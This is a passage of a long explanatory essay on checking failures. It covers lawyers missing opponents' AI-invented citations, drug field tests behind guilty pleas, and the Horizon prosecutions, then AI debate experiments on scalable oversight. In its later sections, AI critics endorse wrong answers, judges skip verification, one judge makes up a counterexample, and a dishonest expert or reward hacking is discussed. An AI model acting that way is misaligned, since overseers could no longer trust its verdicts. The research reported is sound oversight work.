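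The ruling is a weaker precedent than this suggests. The judges gave a second reason for refusing the fees, which was that the defendants hadn't filed a statement of what the fees were. They didn't say whether either reason would have been enough alone, and they still awarded the defendants the ordinary costs of the appeal. But lawyers who share Stephens's reading of the ruling have a new reason to check their opponents' citations, even if the judges meant something else.

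In *Nuvola*, Miller fined Knaak $1,000, referred him to the state's disciplinary board and ordered him to give five talks on the dangers of AI in legal work. She did not fine Braun, because he had not cited any invented cases himself. But she called his failure to find Knaak's troubling and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". In her view, lawyers on both sides have to do a basic check of the cases the other side cites. She pointed out that Westlaw, a legal database, has a tool that lists the authorities in an opponent's brief, though she had found the invented cases by looking them up manually.

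The harshest consequence, forfeiture, fell on the client, Torres. The judges could have reconsidered the order, which relied on non-existent law, but they refused to excuse his lawyer's breach of duty. They let the order stand to give other lawyers a reason to check citations.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls punishing lawyers "whose own submissions are accurate" a slippery slope. The main rules on false filings apply to what a lawyer signs or tells the court, not to what an opponent says. Stephens concedes that California's conduct rules don't explicitly require lawyers to check an opponent's citations. The state's reporting duty, as he describes it, applies to lawyers who know of credible evidence of misconduct, so a lawyer who never checks the citations may have nothing to report. A general duty to check would also make clients pay for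 work the other side should have done.

Dawson answers that lawyers already owe this work to their own clients, because they have to respond to the other side's arguments, and reading the cases behind those arguments would reveal the ones that don't exist. Wilkinson himself accepts that standards have changed. He says lawyers used to look up an opponent's citations mainly when something seemed off, and judges no longer find that sufficient.

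His objection is strongest against fines. It is weaker against the refusal of fees in *Noland*, which took nothing the defendants' lawyers already had, though their clients did have to pay for answering a frivolous appeal. It doesn't apply to Torres's lawyer at all, because she made an inaccurate submission of her own when she put *Twigg* and *Teegarden* into a proposed order.

How much checking courts can fairly expect also depends on the type of error. Confirming that a case exists is quick, but confirming that it supports an argument means reading it. AI can do some of this work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five AI models as checkers. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors when it could work through several steps, averaging 15.3 per excerpt.

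However, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together, the two figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer who passed them all on to the judge would make more unfounded objections than sound ones. Later models probably do better, but all five tested models struggled with subtle errors. Liu and colleagues also warn that the need for commercial databases disadvantages people who can't afford them and AI checkers that lack access.

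Another option is to give the author more responsibility. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar change to court rules elsewhere. The judges in Torres's appeal recommended that California consider rules for orders that the parties draft, where an unchecked citation can become part of a court's own ruling.

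A lawyer's signature on a brief doesn't prove that the lawyer checked it. Under Federal Rule 11, signing a brief already certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. All four lawyers in *Withers* had their signatures on briefs that cited invented cases, and two of them hadn't checked what they were certifying because they trusted a colleague to have done it.

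## Drug tests and accounting software that both sides relied on

A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation alone, but checking a drug test or accounting software requires a laboratory or records that another company holds. In the United States, hundreds of people pleaded guilty to drug offences after a $2 colour test wrongly indicated that they had drugs. In the United Kingdom, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, wrongly showed that money was missing. In each country, both the prosecution and the defence depended on a single instrument.

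### What a colour test detects

Police officers use roadside kits to test a suspected drug where they find it. The officer puts a sample into a pouch or vial of chemicals and watches for a colour change. One common test for cocaine uses cobalt thiocyanate, which turns from pink to blue on contact with the drug. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Busted*, more than 80 other compounds also turn it blue, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners.

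The test can't tell these apart because it reacts to a chemical group, a part of the molecule that many substances share. *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center, contrasts the test with laboratory methods such as mass spectrometry, which identify a compound from its structure.

Officers can also misread the colours. Heat and cold change how quickly a colour develops, and flashing police lights make the colour hard to judge. ProPublica found that sheriff's deputies in Hillsborough County, Florida, produced 15 false positives for methamphetamine in seven months of 2014 because they misunderstood which colours counted as positive.

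In 1974 the National Bureau of Standards warned police not to use drug test kits as the sole evidence that something was a drug. Nearly every American jurisdiction bars the results from trial, so prosecutors need a laboratory report there. But few drug cases go to trial. In Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, 99.5% of convictions for drug possession came from guilty pleas.

### From a crumb to a guilty plea

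In August 2010, Houston police stopped a car belonging to Amy Albritton, an apartment manager visiting from Louisiana, and found a white crumb on the floor. An officer tested a piece of it and arrested her for possessing crack cocaine.

Albritton told her court-appointed lawyer, Dan Richardson, that the police were mistaken. By her account, this didn't persuade him, because the test had come back positive. The prosecutor was offering 45 days in the county jail, of which she would probably serve half. The maximum sentence was two years in state prison. She pleaded guilty within 48 hours of her arrest and served 21 days. She lost her job and the free apartment that came with it.

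The crumb sat in the Houston police laboratory for six months before an analyst tested it by mass spectrometry in February 2011. It did not match cocaine or any other compound in the laboratory's database, and may have been food. The white powder that officers had also seized from a box of over-the-counter painkiller turned out to be the painkiller.

The laboratory had been emailing results like this to the district attorney's office for years, and it is unclear whether anyone there followed up. In 2014 a prosecutor, Inger Chandler, found hundreds of the messages in an inbox after a reporter asked about wrongful drug convictions. The office then wrote to Albritton, but she had moved and never got the letter. She learned the result from ProPublica's reporters about five years after her arrest. An appeals court overturned her conviction in June 2016.

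ProPublica identified 212 people whom Houston police had arrested over substances that weren't illegal drugs. All of them had pleaded guilty, and 93% went to jail or prison. The median time from arrest to plea was four days, compared with 22 days for defendants who did have drugs but whose test had indicated the wrong drug or whose drugs had been recorded at the wrong weight.

The laboratory's delays varied too much for any one case to be typical. Harold Monroe's result came six days after his plea, according to the National Registry of Exonerations, but the report on it went unnoticed for months. Medill on the Hill's *Texas county highlights U.S. plea bargaining problem* (2016) describes a two-month wait for Eric Polk, and *Crime lab delays plea mill culture* (2014) describes a ten-month wait for Rosa Sade Bates. Some delays lasted as long as four years.

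By the end of 2016, Harris County had 140 drug exonerations, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2016*. In 94 of them, police had arrested the person based on a field test. In the others, officers had judged by sight and mistaken, for example, a hand-rolled cigarette for marijuana.

The county's total is high partly because its laboratory went on testing samples after defendants had pleaded guilty. Miller and colleagues cite a 2019 federal survey in which 46% of laboratories said they don't analyse a sample after a guilty plea. A laboratory that never tests those samples can't discover that any of the pleas were false.

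### Why defendants pleaded before the laboratory reported

Pleading guilty delayed the laboratory test. Houston's laboratory tested samples from the few pending cases first, because prosecutors needed its report for trial, and left samples from finished cases for later. If Albritton had refused the deal, the laboratory would probably have tested the crumb much sooner.

But defendants who refused to plead guilty and couldn't make bail had to wait in jail, and a reform campaigner told The Texas Tribune that people in this position often pleaded guilty to get out. When Harris County later began to require laboratory reports, defendants typically waited three weeks to see a judge. Albritton spent 21 days in jail after pleading guilty. Counting only time in jail, she would have gained nothing by waiting three weeks, even if she had been certain of the result, and she would have risked two years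 if she was wrong. Waiting could have kept her record clean, which turned out to matter much more than three weeks in jail. In the checking model, the test cost the county little, but c for the defendant was weeks in jail.

In some places prosecutors made checking even harder. Miller and colleagues describe one jurisdiction, from a 2011 study, where prosecutors offered a misdemeanour plea based on a positive field test. If the defendant refused, they filed the case as a felony and only then sent the sample to the laboratory. In Jacksonville, Florida, prosecutors had samples tested only once a court had set a trial date. Kena'z Edwards couldn't afford bail and spent more than three months in jail there over a bottle of lidocaine, an anaesthetic, that had tested positive for cocaine.

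The Houston cases show that innocent people do plead guilty, although a maker of one of the kits argued that an innocent person is "probably not going to plead", according to the ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty*. Defence lawyers didn't always prevent these pleas. Cynthia Cline, who negotiated Bates's plea, said the earlier offers are sometimes "the best you're going to get". Richardson asked ProPublica, "The entire country works on these field-test kits, right?" He says Albritton turned down an alternative that might have let her wait for the laboratory result outside jail, but she says she never heard of it.

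Some defendants probably believed the test. The National Registry of Exonerations suggests that some thought they were carrying illegal drugs, and 162 of the 212 people in Houston had criminal histories involving drugs. Someone who had unknowingly bought fake cocaine would have had no reason to question a positive result. In those cases both sides believed the same false result, and only the laboratory could have corrected it.

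Albritton's case was different because she disputed the result. The prosecutor and her own lawyer shared the blind spot, since both trusted the same kit. She had reason to doubt the kit but could not test the crumb herself.

### How many people the tests falsely implicate

The Quattrone Center released the report by Miller and colleagues in January 2024. It contains the first national estimate of how many people police arrest each year after a colour test wrongly indicates drugs. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

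1.55 million drug arrests × 49.9% involving a colour test × 3.7% involving no illegal drug

With unrounded inputs, the estimate is about 28,800 arrests a year, which most accounts round to 30,000. The arrest total used in the calculation comes from FBI data for 2010 to 2019, with statistical estimates for police agencies that didn't report in enough detail. The share involving a colour test is the average of answers from 69 agencies.

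The 3.7% is the weakest of the three figures. It is the share of all suspected drugs sent to laboratories that turned out to contain no illegal drug. Miller and colleagues used it in place of the share of positive colour tests that are wrong, which nobody knows. It includes samples that no officer had tested in the field, which probably makes the rate too high if the kits are any use. It also leaves out cases that never reached a laboratory. If police and prosecutors tended to drop the weakest cases first, the rate would be too low.

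The 3.7% is also a simple average of seven rates, ranging from 1.3% in Wyoming to 6.6% in Virginia. The lowest rate would give about 10,000 false arrests a year and the highest about 51,000. Even 10,000 is a large number, so the report's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate.

Miller and colleagues' claims about convictions are less well supported. In one comparison, they assume that 90% of these arrests end in a conviction and conclude that there may be more wrongful convictions for drug offences than for all other crimes combined. They didn't measure how many of the people arrested pleaded guilty.

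### Requiring a laboratory report before a plea

In 2015 Harris County's district attorney, Devon Anderson, banned plea deals in drug-possession cases until the laboratory had reported its results. ProPublica found that dismissals then rose by 31%, mostly because laboratory results cleared the defendants. Those defendants still had to wait for the results, and three weeks in jail is long enough to lose a job or a home.

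According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the county's policy still let prosecutors in felony cases offer a plea deal without a laboratory test if the deal involved no further time in custody. This spares some people the wait for a test, but it also gives an innocent person in jail a strong reason to plead guilty and go home. Multnomah County, Oregon, adopted a stricter rule that requires a laboratory report in every drug prosecution. Its prosecutors had checked guilty pleas going back to 2010 and found five people who had possessed no illegal drug.

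Houston's police announced in 2017 that they would stop using drug field test kits, Clarke reports in *Houston Police End Use of Error-Prone Drug Field Tests*. But many other places still allow guilty pleas that rest on a field test alone. Of the 18 prosecutors' offices that completed the Quattrone Center's survey, 16 allowed guilty pleas without a laboratory test, though all 18 required one before trial.

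In March 2026 Colorado became the first state with a law protecting defendants against faulty roadside drug tests, according to Reason's *Colorado Becomes First State To Protect Defendants Against Faulty Roadside Drug Tests* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020* (2026), officers who have used a colour test must issue a summons rather than arrest someone solely for low-level possession. Before accepting a guilty plea, the judge must warn the defendant that these tests produce false positives and that the defendant may ask for laboratory testing.

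The law doesn't require the laboratory test, so a defendant can still plead guilty without one. The summons may help more than the warning, because people waiting at home lose much less by asking for a test than people waiting in jail. Colorado legislative staff expected that the bill could lead to more laboratory tests and more trials.

### How a Horizon shortfall became evidence

American courts distrusted colour tests enough to keep them out of most trials. English courts began from the opposite assumption about Horizon.

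Subpostmasters ran most Post Office branches under contract. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and maintained, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock it should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office usually expected them to repay the shortfall. Some subpostmasters signed accounts that they knew didn't balance, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office investigated many of these cases and brought the prosecutions itself, often with no proof beyond Horizon's figures that any money had gone missing.

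The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The yearly rate rose about sevenfold. The increase could have meant that Horizon was exposing thefts the old accounts had hidden, or that it was reporting shortfalls that didn't exist. Telling the two apart required a proper examination of the system.

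The law gave the Post Office little reason to carry one out. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Courts in England and Wales now presume that it was "unless there is evidence to the contrary", as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces this rule to an act of 1999.

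A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was working. But the best evidence of a fault is usually in the records of the company that runs the computer. A commentary in *Regina v Seema Misra* (2015), a published transcript of one of the Horizon trials, points out that people challenging digital evidence seldom have enough signs of a fault to persuade a judge to order the disclosure of these records.

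### An expert who asked for the data

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied the theft, and her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault. Unlike most defendants in Garrett and Neufeld's study, she had an expert, Charles McLachlan.

McLachlan began work in September 2009. His February 2010 progress report (McLachlan, 2010) lists possible faults and the investigation each would need. One possibility was that poorly designed screens in Horizon led users to enter the wrong figures.

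Fujitsu held much of the information he needed, and he had to deal with Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who was also the prosecution's expert. In March 2010, Jenkins (2010) told him by email that he had obtained the transaction logs for December 2006 to December 2007, which contained 431,490 transactions. Jenkins had already searched them for failed debit-card payments, which he took to be one of the defence's main points. That search could test one explanation for the shortfall but could reveal little about faults elsewhere in the system.

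The Post Office's lawyers wanted Jenkins to defeat McLachlan's case rather than help him test it. In an email, Post Office lawyer Jarnail Singh told Jenkins to meet McLachlan and discuss his concerns "so you can deal with it and rebut it" (Singh, 2010). The Independent reported that Singh also asked for the "shortest span" of logs that would "disprove or rebut" McLachlan's conclusions. The prosecuting barrister, Warwick Tatford, later called this advice "disastrous".

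Tatford had put pressure on Jenkins too. Jenkins had drafted a statement saying that McLachlan's theories didn't seem to have "a thorough justification". According to RollOnFriday, Tatford asked for "slightly stronger wording" and suggested saying that the theories had no evidential basis at all. But McLachlan couldn't gather much evidence for or against his theories without more data from Fujitsu, so the statement made it sound as if they had failed when they hadn't been tested.

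In May 2010 McLachlan asked for material about the central Horizon system and estimated that the work would take him 42 hours. The prosecution refused and told the defence to apply for a court order, according to the note it wrote at the time (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Regina -v- Seema Misra Attendance Note*, 2010). The note also says the judge called 42 hours of work "a complete waste of public money". Disclosure was still in dispute when the trial opened in October. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant.

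The prosecution did disclose one fault, the Callendar Square bug. In his statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), Tatford said he had told Jenkins to be frank with McLachlan about any others. He also said he had known of no Horizon bugs when he prosecuted another subpostmaster, Carl Page, in 2005–06. If so, even the prosecution's barrister relied on Horizon without knowing what Fujitsu knew about it.

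Tatford acknowledged to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that disclosure in Misra's case had "failed". He couldn't see how McLachlan could have worked without considerable help from Fujitsu, and he wondered whether the prosecution should have hired an independent expert as well. Such an expert would have had less reason than Jenkins to defend Horizon, but would have needed the same Fujitsu records as McLachlan.

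Misra's side suspected the right thing, had a good reason to check and had found someone able to do it, so this was not a shared blind spot. In the checking model, d was low only because the other side controlled the data. The judge's remark about public money also suggests how refusing a request for more data can look reasonable at the time, since someone who presumes that the computer works sees the request as a search for a fault that isn't there.

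### What happened when experts saw the records

Later, about 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and experts for both sides could study Fujitsu's records of known errors. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that the version of Horizon used in Misra's branch was not robust. An opponent with access to the records could therefore detect the errors. In Houston, the laboratory already had the samples, but its results came after guilty pleas had ended the cases.

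In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It ruled that the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with Horizon or investigate them properly, and that these defendants could not have had fair trials. Most of the other convictions stood until 24 May 2024, when Parliament quashed them through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act.

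The presumption about computers has outlasted the convictions. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it. BCS, the professional body for computing, called it "increasingly unfit", according to Computer Weekly, and the former lawyer Stephen Mason proposed a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called reform urgent and noted that a bug in the court service's own software had caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

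The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device captures or records, according to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The change would presumably cover a shortfall calculated by Horizon but not an ordinary phone photograph. The distinction could be hard to apply, since software also processes much of what a device records.

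The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed no decision, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

Abolishing the presumption that computers work properly might not have been enough to help Misra. Under the 1984 act, a party could usually show that a computer was working properly with a signed certificate from someone responsible for running it. If that rule had still applied in 2010, a Fujitsu employee could have signed a certificate for Horizon, and McLachlan would still have needed Fujitsu's data to prove the certificate wrong.

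## An experiment that measured whether AI judges and critics check

Court records seldom show whether a lawyer or judge checked a claim before accepting it, but AI judges usually write out their reasoning, so researchers can count how often they checked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did this for five pairings of AI models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). Three of the judges checked for themselves before most of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The other two checked much less when a critic was present, and debate made no clear difference to accuracy in those pairings.

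### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In each trial, a critic reviews an answer written by a proposer that runs on the same model. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker model rules on whether the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with consultancy. They also ran both versions without the speeches, so that the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first review.

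Three pairings worked on nearly 1,000 competitive programming problems, where an answer is correct if the program passes hidden tests. The other two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues needed problems with dependable answers. In their earlier debates about BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to unclear instructions and faulty tests, which failed reasonable programs. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which is impossible.

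The experiment scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never recognizes a wrong answer.

### When the critic helped

The table shows how much debate changed each judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before a correct verdict. The ranges cover the versions with and without speeches. Numbers such as 122B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

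| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
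| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the other two, it made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.

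In the successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges endorsed wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed a wrong answer in 18% of consultancy trials but 8% of debates.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first review. In the three successful pairings, the verdict after that review matched the verdict after the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, stopping after the first review cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6. In Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination, by contrast, the chance to reply mattered a good deal. The proposer's reply may have mattered less here because the judges could test an objection against the problem themselves.

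Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge working alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

Debate's benefit depended on the critic's advantage over the judge. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that played the critic, debate's gain shrank from 14 points to 3, because the larger judge did much better without help. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough for debate to help. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly, and this gap appeared in all five pairings, including the two where debate didn't help.

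The experiment can't show that both conditions are necessary, because both held in the three pairings where debate helped and neither held in the other two. Even a careful judge might have gained nothing from a critic that was no better than itself.

### Judges that checked less when a critic was present

Elasky and colleagues measured checking by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written verdicts and fill in a questionnaire about each. A verdict counted as verified if the judge had, for example, traced the program on an input, worked out a puzzle's rule for itself or built a counterexample, but not if it had only restated a debater's claim.

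The gpt-oss judge checked before 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but before only 16% to 31% when there was one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. For these two judges, the critic seems to have replaced the judge's own check, though it was supposed to give the judge more to check. This happened even though the prompt told the judge to trace the program on at least one example and added, "Do NOT skip this step."

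Skipping the check had little effect on the gpt-oss judge's overall score, which was 77.7% in consultancy and 78.7% in debate. One reason may be that when the gpt-oss critic agreed with an answer, the answer was correct 79% of the time. But a judge that relies on the critic has no way to catch the error in the other 21% of cases. The AI reviewer found signs of checking in none of the judge's errors that it sampled from debates, compared with 35% of those from consultancy.

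Judges that kept checking could benefit even from a critic that reached the wrong conclusion. In one grid puzzle, the proposer's answer contained two copies of the test grid, in different corners. The critic noticed that a similar example had no second copy, but it dropped the objection because it couldn't say what the right cells were, and agreed with the answer. The judge, Opus 4.5, checked the examples, found that each one contained its starting grid exactly once, and correctly rejected the answer, which had 165 of its 400 cells wrong. In consultancy, the same judge had endorsed a wrong answer to this puzzle after checking only the parts that the consultant pointed to.

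The scores alone don't show whether the judges checked the critics' work. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic. The main reason to think these judges didn't copy is the reviewer's finding that they did their own work before at least 91% of their correct verdicts in debates.

A judge can also introduce an error when it tries to check. Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected a correct program that both debaters had accepted. Its stated reason was that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, but a condition in the program prevented this. They suspect that requiring an independent counterexample in the prompt made the judge more likely to make one up.

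### What the critics missed

Across the five pairings, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all debates. Most of the answers were correct, so these figures understate how often critics failed to catch a wrong one. When the answer was wrong, the Gemini critic endorsed it 22% of the time, the Opus critic 51% and the gpt-oss critic 53%.

In the Opus pairing, the critic missed half of the wrong answers but still helped. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it wrongly rejected a correct one in 21% of trials, often because it couldn't solve the puzzle itself. With the critic's review, this fell to under 1%. Much of the critic's help came from agreeing with correct answers for good reasons.

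The AI reviewer examined the mistaken endorsements in four of the five pairings. In 85% to 100% of them, the critic had adopted the proposer's rule for the puzzle, or its account of what the program should do, and checked the answer against that instead of the problem. Such a critic may do a lot of careful work and still have almost no chance of finding the error. In the checking model, c is high and d is close to zero.

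A mathematics problem from a pilot study shows how this can look to a judge. The proposer had to find the number of candies needed for 25 students, but it misread the question and gave the wrong answer, 300. The critic wrote that the derivation was "logically sound" and the arithmetic "verified", and the arithmetic may well have been correct.

Unfounded objections were less common. Critics attacked a correct answer in 1% to 2% of debates about grid puzzles and 3% to 11% of debates about programs. In the weakest pairing, however, about one objection in three was unfounded. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because judges can spot a false objection more easily in a puzzle than in a program. Each puzzle comes with several worked examples, which limit what a critic can plausibly claim about its rule, but a false account of what a program does can convince a judge that isn't running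 it.

In one such case, the critic traced a correct program by hand but skipped the step that lowered a counter, so it got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same trace.

### A wrong formula that nobody tested

Elasky and colleagues take their main example of a judge that failed to check from "Blocked Points", a problem on the programming-contest site Codeforces. Given a whole number n, the program must find how many grid points have to be blocked to separate all points within distance n of the centre from all points farther away. The problem gives sample answers of 4 for n = 1, 8 for n = 2 and 16 for n = 3.

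The gpt-oss proposer rounded n up to the next power of two and multiplied by four. This gives the right answer for all three samples, but at n = 4 the program prints 16. The correct answer is 20, which anyone can confirm by working through the brute-force solution in *CF 392A Blocked Points*.

The critic was right to disagree with the answer, but its reason was wrong. It claimed that the program multiplied n by four and would print 12 for n = 3, but the program prints 16. In its next speech, the critic accepted the proposer's false formula as proved and insisted that the program didn't implement it. It also claimed that the program would print 0 for n = 0, where the correct answer is 1.

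The judge traced the program for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 and saw that the critic had misread it. It then ruled the program correct, with 99% confidence. For n = 10 it gave 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer, but the correct answer is 56. The problem gives no sample for n = 10, so the judge apparently took its expected answer from the false formula.

The full transcript at the end of the paper by Elasky and colleagues shows that the code has a safeguard for n = 0, an instruction to print 1. The judge was right about this safeguard, and the critic's counterexample was wrong. Elasky and colleagues, however, say that the program prints 4 for that input and that the judge invented the safeguard.

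Checking still failed in this case, but in a different way. The proposer and critic disagreed about what the program did, and the judge settled that dispute correctly. But the proposer and critic both accepted the same false formula, and none of the three tested it, although counting the points for n = 4 would have exposed the mistake. The proposer and critic were the same model and the judge was a smaller one from the same family, so they may tend to miss the same errors, though one debate can't establish that.

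### How reliable the measurements are

The misread example is a reason for some caution about the verification rates, which come from an AI reviewer that read transcripts like this one. Elasky and colleagues had not yet compared the reviewer's labels with a human's. They argue that a reviewer that was consistently too strict or too lenient would distort all the rates alike and leave the differences between formats intact. That's true only if the reviewer's errors don't depend on the format. If a judge uses its verdict to answer a critic, the reviewer might think the judge only summarized the debate, even when it also checked the program.

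Still, the drop for the gpt-oss judge is probably too large to be sampling error. Its rates fell by about 50 points, while each rate is based on 51 to 89 verdicts and has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points.

Five pairings are also too few to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the problems. Debate helped both pairings that worked on grid puzzles but only one of the three that worked on programs, and no model judged both kinds of problem.

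The design also departs from the theory of debate. The prompt for the programming problems called the exchange a "COLLABORATIVE code review". It told the critic to agree with a reasonable solution, and said that both sides could win if the solution was correct and the critic endorsed it. Such a critic has less reason to search for faults than an opponent who wins only when the proposer loses. The judge's instructions also told it to favour "correct" when in doubt. Some of the mistaken endorsements may therefore come from the prompts. The models also weren't trained on the outcomes of these debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would make critics search harder.

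### Human judges and persuasive debaters

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), human judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued assigned sides of a two-choice question, such as one about past US policy on supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

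The improvement brought people to 57.6% accuracy, only slightly above the 50% they would get by guessing. With roughly 90 people in the debate group, that isn't clearly better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by their confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

The AI judges had much less room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% before the debates to 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at about 85% but fell to 79%, which may be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B failed most clearly, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. The study didn't record whether judges verified the debaters' claims, so it can't show whether Gemma failed for the same reason as the gpt-oss judge.

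Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, heavier on jargon, logically fallacious or built around an early impression. These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The researchers rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the effect was not due to which side was right.

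None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The "longer" arguments also contained an extra reason, so people who found them more convincing weren't responding to length alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be for ordinary rhetoric. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways the judge, so the result is relevant to systems trained that way.

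### Experts that can change their minds

Debaters with assigned sides must keep defending an answer even after hearing a good reason to abandon it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Two AI experts that had given different answers to a difficult question looked for the point their disagreement depended on. After every exchange, each expert could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

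The judge was right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates in which neither expert could concede. The collaborative method did better in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. Debate also did worse than showing the judge each expert's arguments with no exchange between the experts, after which the judge was right 57.0% of the time.

The judges added very little to these results. The experts agreed on all but 12 of about 620 questions, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge that almost never rejects a consensus is hardly verifying it, though Jiang and colleagues describe it as doing so. More than a third of its final answers were wrong, nearly all because the experts had agreed on a wrong answer. Always siding with the more accurate expert of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly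 more often than the discussions were, though an overseer might not know which expert that was. With stronger judges the advantage disappeared, and debate did slightly better.

The method also depends on experts that honestly try to find the right answer. A dishonest expert could hold out until the other gave in, and this judge would almost certainly accept the result. The experiment doesn't test what happens when both experts start with the same error, because Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one expert was initially right. At least one expert therefore always had a reason to object.

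## Training an AI critic to win against an AI solver

The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied were not trained to win debates, and they often endorsed wrong answers. Rewarding a critic for winning might make it look harder for errors, but it might also learn to object without looking if that wins just as often.

Some researchers have trained debaters this way. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael rewarded AI debaters for winning arguments about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer, Greig and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used mathematics problems. The judge could read the whole problem and solution, but the debaters became better at mathematics than the judge.

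### One model in both roles

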